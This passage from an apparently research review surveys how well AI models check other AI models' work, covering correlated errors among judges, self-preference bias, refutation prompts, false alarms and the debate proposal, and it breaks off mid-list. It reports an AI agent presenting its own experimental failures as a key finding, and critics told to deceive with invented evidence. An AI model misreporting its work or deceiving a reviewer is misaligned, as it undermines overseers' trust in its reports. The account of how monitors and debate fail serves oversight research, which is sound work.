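A reviewer can pass a wrong answer because the answer misleads nearly every model, or because of a flaw specific to the two models being used. Both do the same harm to someone relying on the review, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. In the first case, replacing the second model with a third won't help much, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where some inputs are hard for every program.

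The multiple-choice format can also make models' errors overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the same letters when Ali rotated the options. But this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain much of the agreement among strong models.

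Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and two good models give the true answer to all of those. On the rest, each model errs 10% of the time, independently of the other. The benchmark will mark both models wrong on about 4% of questions. About three quarters of these apparent shared errors will come from the key, and on those the two models will have given identical answers. If each model instead erred on 40% of the correctly keyed questions, the key would account for only about a sixth of the apparent shared errors. Bad keys could therefore produce some of the greater agreement between more accurate models that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found.

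Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain all shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims as true or false. One dataset consists of curated statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", with almost no labelling mistakes. The models' errors on it still had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels.

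### A judge of a different kind

Language models from different companies are the same kind of system, so a judge with another design might err on different items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text or reasoning. The paper compared both with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 items that people had already judged. Each item was one criterion applied to one piece of work, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply.

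From each of seven sets that use rating scales, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors, meaning verdicts that differed from the human label. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them repeated Jev's wrong answer. Judges that all mark harshly would agree fairly often anyway, so the researchers calculated how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. They did the same for the Decider, and then tried each company's more expensive model.

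| Confident errors of | Cheaper judges repeating them | Expected | Costlier judges repeating them | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% | 94.8% | 52.0% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of those may be defensible verdicts that went against a narrow majority of raters. Rater disagreement can't explain the repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous, but there are few of those.

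The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests, because its training code labels some artificial examples with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges. TypeSafe doesn't disclose what it trained Jev on.

The overlap in errors limited the gain from combining judges. Since decision models are cheap, one could give the first verdict and pass only the cases it is uncertain about to a language-model judge. This is more accurate than using the language-model judge alone only if the decision model's confident verdicts are right where the language model is wrong more often than the reverse. Even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight, no such combination using the cheaper judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. A jury that pooled the judges' verdicts was not clearly more accurate than its best member.

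These judges came from five companies and had two different designs, yet their errors mostly overlapped, so using judges from different vendors does not guarantee independent errors.

### Answers without fixed options

An essay or a program can be wrong in many ways, so two models may fail on the same task without making the same mistake. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 real-world calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the models' results, scored as right or wrong. These correlations show that the models tend to fail on the same problems, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. If one model answers 40 and another 52, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

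Forecasting gives a higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. Such correlations are hard to interpret because some events are unpredictable. Two forecasters who say 50% every time will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistake. The models and people also forecast different questions, which makes the gap between them less meaningful.

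*From Outliers to Errors* (2026), by contrast, found that models usually made major errors on different passages. It examined four models' English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. At least one model made a major error on 150 passages. Only one model did so on 132 of them, two models on 17, three on 1, and all four on none. However, the study judged only translations above a threshold on a score meant to pick out outliers. Any major error in a translation below the threshold would have gone uncounted, which makes errors look more specific to one model than they are.

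In all these studies, models separately answer the same question or judge the same claim. A reviewer, however, sees the target's answer. This may help, since checking a worked solution can be easier than producing one, or it may hurt, since a plausible argument can mislead the reviewer too. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that another generated.

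### Self-preference

When a model judges its own answers, it may favour them as well as repeat its errors. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models at better than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the models that recognised it more reliably also favoured it more strongly. This suggested that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them.

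But a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful preference, where a judge favours its own incorrect answer, was most common on tasks the judge itself did badly. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to favour their own answers. Having judges write out long reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference.

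According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more so.

When no answer key exists, researchers need another way to decide what score an answer deserves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This keeps the judge's preference for its own text out of the standard, but not errors that the judge shares with the three models. If all four accept the same wrong answer, the method treats the judge's high score as deserved.

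Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose a set of story constraints from a shared list, then score the sets. With authorship hidden, the models no longer favoured their own choices. They scored them slightly lower, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had chosen it.

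Removing the author's name before review is therefore easy and worthwhile. It may not be enough for ordinary prose, where the style can still reveal the author. It also doesn't stop a judge from accepting an error because it would have made the same one.

A model might also overrate its own work because it can't see what is wrong with it, and recent models still fall short on realistic tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from Epoch's own work, which includes designing graphics and planning research. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

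In the group's previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A weak judge could easily miss this mistake and rate the report too highly, whether or not it recognised the report as its own. If a model preferred its own flawed report to a better one by a person, the cause could be a preference for familiar text or the same lack of judgement that led to the flaw. To help tell these apart, other models could compare the two reports with the authors' names removed. If they also chose the worse report, self-preference could not be the whole explanation.

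### Choosing a second model

Gorbett and colleagues ran the most direct test of model families, using probes to compare 15 models from five families. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

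The joint-miss formula explains why so little changed. Its first term, the product of the two error rates, doesn't depend on correlation. Among the families with more than one model, that term stayed at about 5% of false claims for the first type of probe. Changing the family could affect only the correlation term, which accounted for about half of the joint misses, and reduced it by about a fifth, from 4.9% to 3.8%. A more accurate second model can reduce both terms, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that greater similarity between the models will offset some of the gain.

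Differences between individual pairs were far larger. The rate at which both models accepted false claims ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. It therefore makes sense to test the specific pair that will be used, on the kind of work the reviewer will check. Kim and colleagues similarly advise checking each combination of judge and target against known answers.

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check established lower bounds of 2% to 11%. Those rates are high partly because half the claims were false by design and the models had to answer yes or no without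 reasoning first. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models before testing them on the task. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than apart, since text with a common structure takes less space. They then removed the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs whose replies differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held structure fixed.

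They also used the measure to pick groups of five models that answered by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. The reduction is useful, but most of the errors remain. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a less encouraging result from Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

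These experiments give little evidence about how strongly a human reviewer's misses correlate with a model's. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on all seven rating-scale sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. That doesn't show that people see what models miss, because the human label defines what counts as an error, and a fault that people and models all overlook would appear in the data as a correct verdict. The labels are also far from perfect. In four of the six sets with several raters, models matched the human label at least as well as one rater matched the others.

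To measure how often people and models miss the same errors, researchers would need errors they can confirm without relying on the human reviewers' judgment, such as planted errors or bugs that a program can demonstrate. People and models would then have to review the same answers separately.

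## Experiments on telling a model to refute an answer

Telling a model to refute an answer is useful if the model then finds errors it would miss in a neutral check, without finding fault with too many correct answers. Few experiments compare the two instructions on the same model. Most of the evidence comes from related experiments, in which models review their own answers, look for planted errors, or are given criticism of correct answers.

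### Reviewing an answer without outside evidence

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains disappeared when the models had no outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using the review.

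On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, a drop of only eight answers, and to 89.0% after two. On 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The earlier studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same everyday-knowledge questions rose to 89.7%.

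A little algebra shows why the key matters so much. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is right, and that after review the model abandons a share $h$ of its right answers and repairs a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)r$$

Review raises accuracy only if $(1-a)r$ is greater than $ah$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects on review, and $h$ is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that starts at 95% accuracy has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. With the answer key, $h$ is zero, so review cannot lower accuracy.

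Changing the wording of the review prompt did not stop accuracy from falling. Llama-2's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the prompt to verify lowered accuracy more than the prompt to report problems.

Newer models, trained to reason step by step before answering, give up right answers less easily (a lower $h$), but the rate at which they correct wrong ones ($r$) is not reliably higher. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) replied to models with stock objections that said the answer looked wrong but gave no argument. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 98% to 93%. On graduate-level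 science questions, GPT-4o corrected 37% of its wrong answers after the stock objection, and o4-mini corrected 24%.

### Writing down suspicions before testing them

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can look for outside evidence themselves. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses such agents to compare refuting with confirming. In its example, an agent has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge the wrong people, because one guest cancelled by message. An agent that looks for ways the charges could be wrong has a reason to read the messages.

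Their method, BLACKSWAN, holds back any action that would change data and takes the model through three stages:

1. The model predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each suspicion has to name a piece of the code that it affects, such as the variable that holds the guest list. The model may not look anything up at this stage.
3. It searches for evidence, using only actions that read data without changing it, and marks every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle yet.

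A single confirmed suspicion stops the action, and the model drafts a replacement. Suspicions the model cannot settle do not block the action, because they usually depend on what happens when the action runs.

Oh and colleagues have the model list its doubts in the second stage and test them in the third, for the same reason that scientists register hypotheses before collecting data. A model that raises and tests doubts together tends to raise ones that are easy to resolve. A fixed list also keeps the model from dropping a doubt unnoticed once the search begins.

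The BLACKSWAN experiments used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. With its reasoning mode on, the agent completed 58.4% of the harder tasks with no checking and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. ACCORD, a rival method that looks for evidence that an action's conditions hold, reached 63.5% in the BLACKSWAN paper's reconstruction and 69.8% in its developers' report. The gap between the two methods can't be attributed to refutation alone, because ACCORD also tells the model to approve by default.

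A further experiment isolates the effect better. With the reasoning mode off, it varied the direction of the check and whether the model wrote down its points before testing them. The table gives the share of harder tasks completed.

| The model asks | Points written down first | Points formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to hold for it to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

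Telling the model to refute the answer added 5.6 percentage points when it first had to commit to a list of suspicions, and practically nothing when it did not. Oh and colleagues conclude that refuting and listing work only in combination, and the figures support this for refuting. Writing the list first may also help a little when the model is told to confirm the answer, since it added 3.4 points there, but BLACKSWAN's results varied by about three points between runs. Someone who tells a critic to refute an answer should therefore also have it list its suspicions before testing them.

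The method checks only actions that the agent proposes, so it has nothing to examine when the agent forgets a required step. Such omissions were the most frequent error for every agent. Even so, BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. One likely reason is that declaring a task finished is itself an action, so the method can check it. BLACKSWAN rejected that declaration in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that succeeded, though some of the successes may have been due to the rejection. ACCORD's rates were 1.8% and 4.1%.

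Overall, BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. These rates include both real faults and false alarms. A false alarm does little harm here, because the model can propose a sound action again, but the extra work accumulates. On three of the four underlying models, BLACKSWAN cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the unchecked agent. The fourth model already completed 77.5% of the harder tasks unaided, and BLACKSWAN raised that rate only to 83.5%.

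### Better detection or a lower bar

A critic that reports more faults may have become better at telling faulty answers from sound ones, or it may only have become readier to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that the critic faults and $F$ the share of sound answers that it faults. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

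The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the critic objects on less evidence.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides figures for this calculation. It measured how often models noticed a missing step in a chain of reasoning, under three prompts.

| Prompt | Omissions caught | Sound chains faulted | $d'$ | $c$ |
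|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Lists kinds of fault | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Targets omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The list of faults helped the critic distinguish faulty chains from sound ones, as it caught far more omissions with the same rate of false alarms. With the prompt that targeted omissions, the critic caught still more, but it also objected to half of the sound chains. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts. A reader can easily overlook a missing step unless prompted to look for it.

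Earlier work in the same session can also change how readily a model reports errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three models maths solutions that people had verified as correct. The models reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of them. The researchers then showed each model a completed exchange in which it had checked, and where necessary corrected, a solution to a different problem. Across all three models and five wordings of the instructions, the false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The models reported errors less readily, but were not detectably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A critic that works through a batch of answers in one session may therefore judge later answers by a different standard, which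 is another reason to give each answer a fresh context.

Models differ in how readily they accept answers by default. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that model judges mostly lean towards accepting. One passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, but another, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. An instruction to refute may correct a lenient critic and make a harsh one useless, so its effect has to be measured on the model that will do the reviewing.

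### Planted errors and contested claims

Research papers are a harder test, since they are long and a fatal error may take up only a sentence. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when told to review them, but did better when told to look for errors. The *FLAWS* benchmark uses only the second instruction. To build it, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter recent machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. They then discarded errors that were too easy to find, including any that the model that planted them could find again. This left 713 papers with one planted error each.

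Five models read the altered papers, and each listed up to ten suspect passages for each paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of papers but ranking it first in only 9.0%. These rates understate how often the models would catch typical errors, because the filtering removed most of the easy ones.

GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had planted itself, all of which it had missed during filtering. The filter used a stricter scoring rule, so the comparison is rough, but a new attempt by the same model can apparently catch some errors that an earlier attempt missed.

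Longer lists catch more errors but take more work to check. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, so someone reading all of them would read about 22 for every planted error found. Someone reading only its first choice for each paper would read about 11. The scoring counts only planted errors. Some of the other passages may identify real flaws in the original papers, and the rest are false alarms.

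A larger number of objections is hard to interpret when no errors were planted. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) tested VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. An advocate looks for support, a skeptic challenges claims that seem supported, and an arbitrator marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. One model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, plays all three parts. Across 40 hypotheses, VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate between two sides with the same instructions.

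The extra contested claims could be faults that the debate missed or false alarms, and the experiment had no answer key for telling them apart. Eze chose hypotheses that researchers were disputing, so "contested" is a plausible verdict for many claims, but VerifyAgent may not have applied it to the right ones. A single critic marked 20.1% as contested, so most of the difference did not require three roles.

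VerifyAgent's advocate and skeptic also made less similar claims than the two sides of the debate. This is partly because the system runs both again when their claims are too alike and forbids any overlap, so their different wording is weak evidence of independent judgement.

### Critics that reject sound code

Programming offers a better test of false alarms, because researchers can pair each faulty program with a correct one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used such pairs for more than 700 small tasks. They asked five models to judge whether each program met its requirement without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. None of the prompts told the model to refute the code, but asking for a fix similarly hints that the code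 is wrong.

The table gives the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected on two sets of tasks.

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

The stricter prompts reduced false passes. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none when also asked for a fix. But its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, about 14 more for each faulty program it stopped accepting.

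Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more correct HumanEval programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, but the increase was smaller, from 26.2% to 36.0%. When asked for an explanation, a small Mistral model instead rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more faulty ones. The longest prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so the models could not use the explanation to reach the verdict. A critic that works through the code before giving a verdict might do better.

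Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. Another 14.1% were objections that the code broke a requirement not stated in the task.

The researchers then checked the objections by running tests on both the original program and the critic's fix. If the original passed, they generally overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false passes rose by at most 2.5 points for any model. Most of this benefit comes from the tests rather than the fix, and someone who already has good tests can run them without a critic. The result matters more for critics that must supply their own test.

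### How often a reported fault is real

Even a fairly accurate critic can be wrong about most of the answers it flags if most answers are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. It flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of the 26 answers it flags, or 31%, are wrong.

In general, if a share $w$ of answers is wrong, the chance that a reported answer really is wrong is

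$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reported}) = \frac{wH}{wH + (1-w)F}$$

The next table applies the same critic to 1,000 answers from better and worse targets.

| Answers that are wrong | Real faults reported | False alarms | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

As the model under attack makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged critic's reports will be wrong. If 1% of answers are wrong, this critic would have to reduce the share of sound answers it flags from 20% to 0.8% for half of its reports to be right.

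The critic's silence is more informative than its reports. In the batch of 100, it reports no error in 74 answers, and only 2 of those are wrong. The risk that an answer is wrong falls from 10% to 2.7%, provided that the critic catches 80% of the errors in question.

Pushing the critic to find more faults makes its reports less reliable. If it caught 90% of the 10 wrong answers but faulted 50% of the 90 sound ones, like the models told to look for omissions, it would report 9 real faults instead of 8, and 45 false alarms instead of 18.

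These figures apply to reports that people accept without testing. They change when each report includes a counterexample and its expected result, which a reviewer can test. Suppose the tests confirm 7 of the 8 real faults and wrongly confirm 1 of the 18 false alarms. Then 7 of the 8 confirmed reports are right, and the reviewer can set the remaining 18 reports aside as unproven.

A test can confirm a false alarm when its expected result is wrong. For example, a critic might object that the median function from the opening example returns 1 for the list 1, 1, 5 when it should return 3. The code does return 1, but 3 would be right only if repeated numbers counted once, which nobody requested. The reviewer therefore has to check the expected result against the request as well as run the code.

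Checkable evidence helps less with errors that the critic does not report. The economist's guide *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) treats each of a critic's findings as a lead for a person to investigate, and a claim that survives attack as supported but not proved.

### Right answers abandoned under criticism

A false alarm does more harm when the target acts on it. In the same batch, suppose the target receives all 26 reports, fixes 4 of the 8 wrong answers and abandons 6 of the 18 correct ones. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, even though the critic was far better than chance.

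Ming and colleagues measured how readily models abandon right answers. In most of their experiments, one model both answered the questions and, in a separate role, criticised the answers. Some critics objected to every answer and others only to right ones. Some used stock objections, some invented studies and statistics, and some quoted real web pages. The researchers told the answering model to assess the criticism carefully and to change its answer only if the criticism warranted it.

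When a critic objected to every answer in a scholarly tone, using invented evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy on the school science questions fell from 96.5% to 54.6%. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%. But on questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to, a more conversational critic reduced o4-mini's accuracy from 91.3% to 77.5%.

To test criticism with real sources, Ming and colleagues built a benchmark called WAFER-QA. A model searched the web for evidence for an answer other than the one in the key, and the researchers kept only the 1,282 questions for which it found such evidence in all three attempts. After one round of this criticism, most of the stronger models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, lost more than 50% of their accuracy. The newer o4-mini lost less accuracy.

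Some of the changed answers were reasonable. One question was which of four products can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the answer key gives plastic bottles. The critic argued for aluminium cans, citing a refinery whose coke goes to aluminium smelters. The source is real and the argument is not absurd. But accuracy fell similarly on the 574 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, where the models had much less reason to change their answers because of an outside source.

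A stronger critic can lower a model's accuracy further. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the science questions fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it faced its own invented criticism, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote the criticism. These critics were told to deceive, so an honest one would probably mislead less often. But an honest critic can still mislead if it is told to refute an answer and has no way to report that it found nothing wrong. A real citation is weaker evidence than a working counterexample, because someone still has to judge whether the source supports the objection.

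### Rejections that nobody made

False alarms add up when any one of several critics can block an answer. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) found in *VIVA LA VIDA* that software failures can make this much worse without anyone noticing.

They built a system to search for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even when part of it is lost. The problem is to find what share of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before recovery becomes impossible. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. If a judge returned no readable verdict, the system recorded that the judge had not approved the proof.

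Twelve claimed proofs reached the judges, and none passed. In ten cases, Claude's review contained no verdict, either because the program could not read its output or because the service returned an error. The system treated a missing verdict as a refusal and required unanimous approval. Both rules are cautious, but together they meant that those ten proofs could not have passed even if they had been perfect. The records looked the same as a unanimous rejection, and the system gave no warning. Recording missing verdicts separately would have exposed the fault.

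When the judges returned verdicts, their disagreements seem to have been useful. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced a solution three times. No expert has determined whether those proofs are correct. Xu and colleagues also note that they cannot separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of asking twice.

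The rejections also affected later attempts, because the system stored useful results from each attempt for reuse. It extracted short mathematical statements from both the proofs and the critiques, and 24 of the 93 it added came from critiques. One critique had corrected a proof by showing that an equation gives 4/9, not 5/8. The system stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that the equation came from a rejected argument.

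Later attempts did encounter such statements. Of the 1,469 answers the store returned, 174 cited at least one. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether these statements misled any later attempt, which would require running the search again without the stored critiques. They suggest labelling each such statement with the argument it was meant to refute, or not extracting statements from critiques at all.

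## Debate between models in theory and in experiments

When a critic is told to refute an answer and nobody replies, a judge may accept a false objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models debate instead. Each model answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

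Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a training method, to reward honest answers to questions people can't judge unaided. They claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. In their design, each debater may choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, then count how often the judge picks the right one.

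### How a debate narrows a dispute

A debate can be much shorter than the argument it settles, because each reply addresses only one disputed point. One example in the proposal is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check them all. Alice has to say how many of her seven lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again.

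| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's splits add up and that 15, which is 3 × 5, is not prime. Doubling the range adds one round, so exposing a false count of the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. If Alice's total were right, she could answer every challenge truthfully and Bob would never reach a false step. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

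### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to study which problems a judge could solve with the help of debate. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer with a proof for the judge to check, the class becomes NP. A debate with polynomially many turns extends it to PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

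The proof treats a debate as a game. Alice can force a win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge sides with her:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_0$ and $x_2$ are Alice's statements, $x_1$ is Bob's, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form.

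The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can decide a debate by inspecting a number of places in the transcript that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

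In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had a lying program commit to a wrong digit before it and an honest program took turns revealing pixels. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit first, the honest program won on 74.4%. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the experiment tested whether selective evidence could mislead the judge, but not whether false statements could.

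### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics questions under rules like these. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal flaw that the honest debater could not find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example also uses primes. Fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who says that the number is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains an actual factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but halving the range doesn't help as it did with Alice's miscount. To say which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for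 the largest such numbers.

Checking a few steps at random is unlikely to find the flaw. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten finds it 1% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because an honest one can look the same as a dishonest one. In both cases, every step that anyone checks is right, and the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concede that in the factoring example an honest debater could probably convince the judge that the liar's claims are unusually hard to check. They found no such sign in the physics arguments.

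Debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions that they have the resources to verify, which undermines the hope that the complexity result raised. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something from long experience and still be unable to give an argument that a layperson can follow step by step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes rules under which the honest side can win using limited computation. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so they lose the advantage of going straight to the disputed step.

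### Probabilities in place of a located flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
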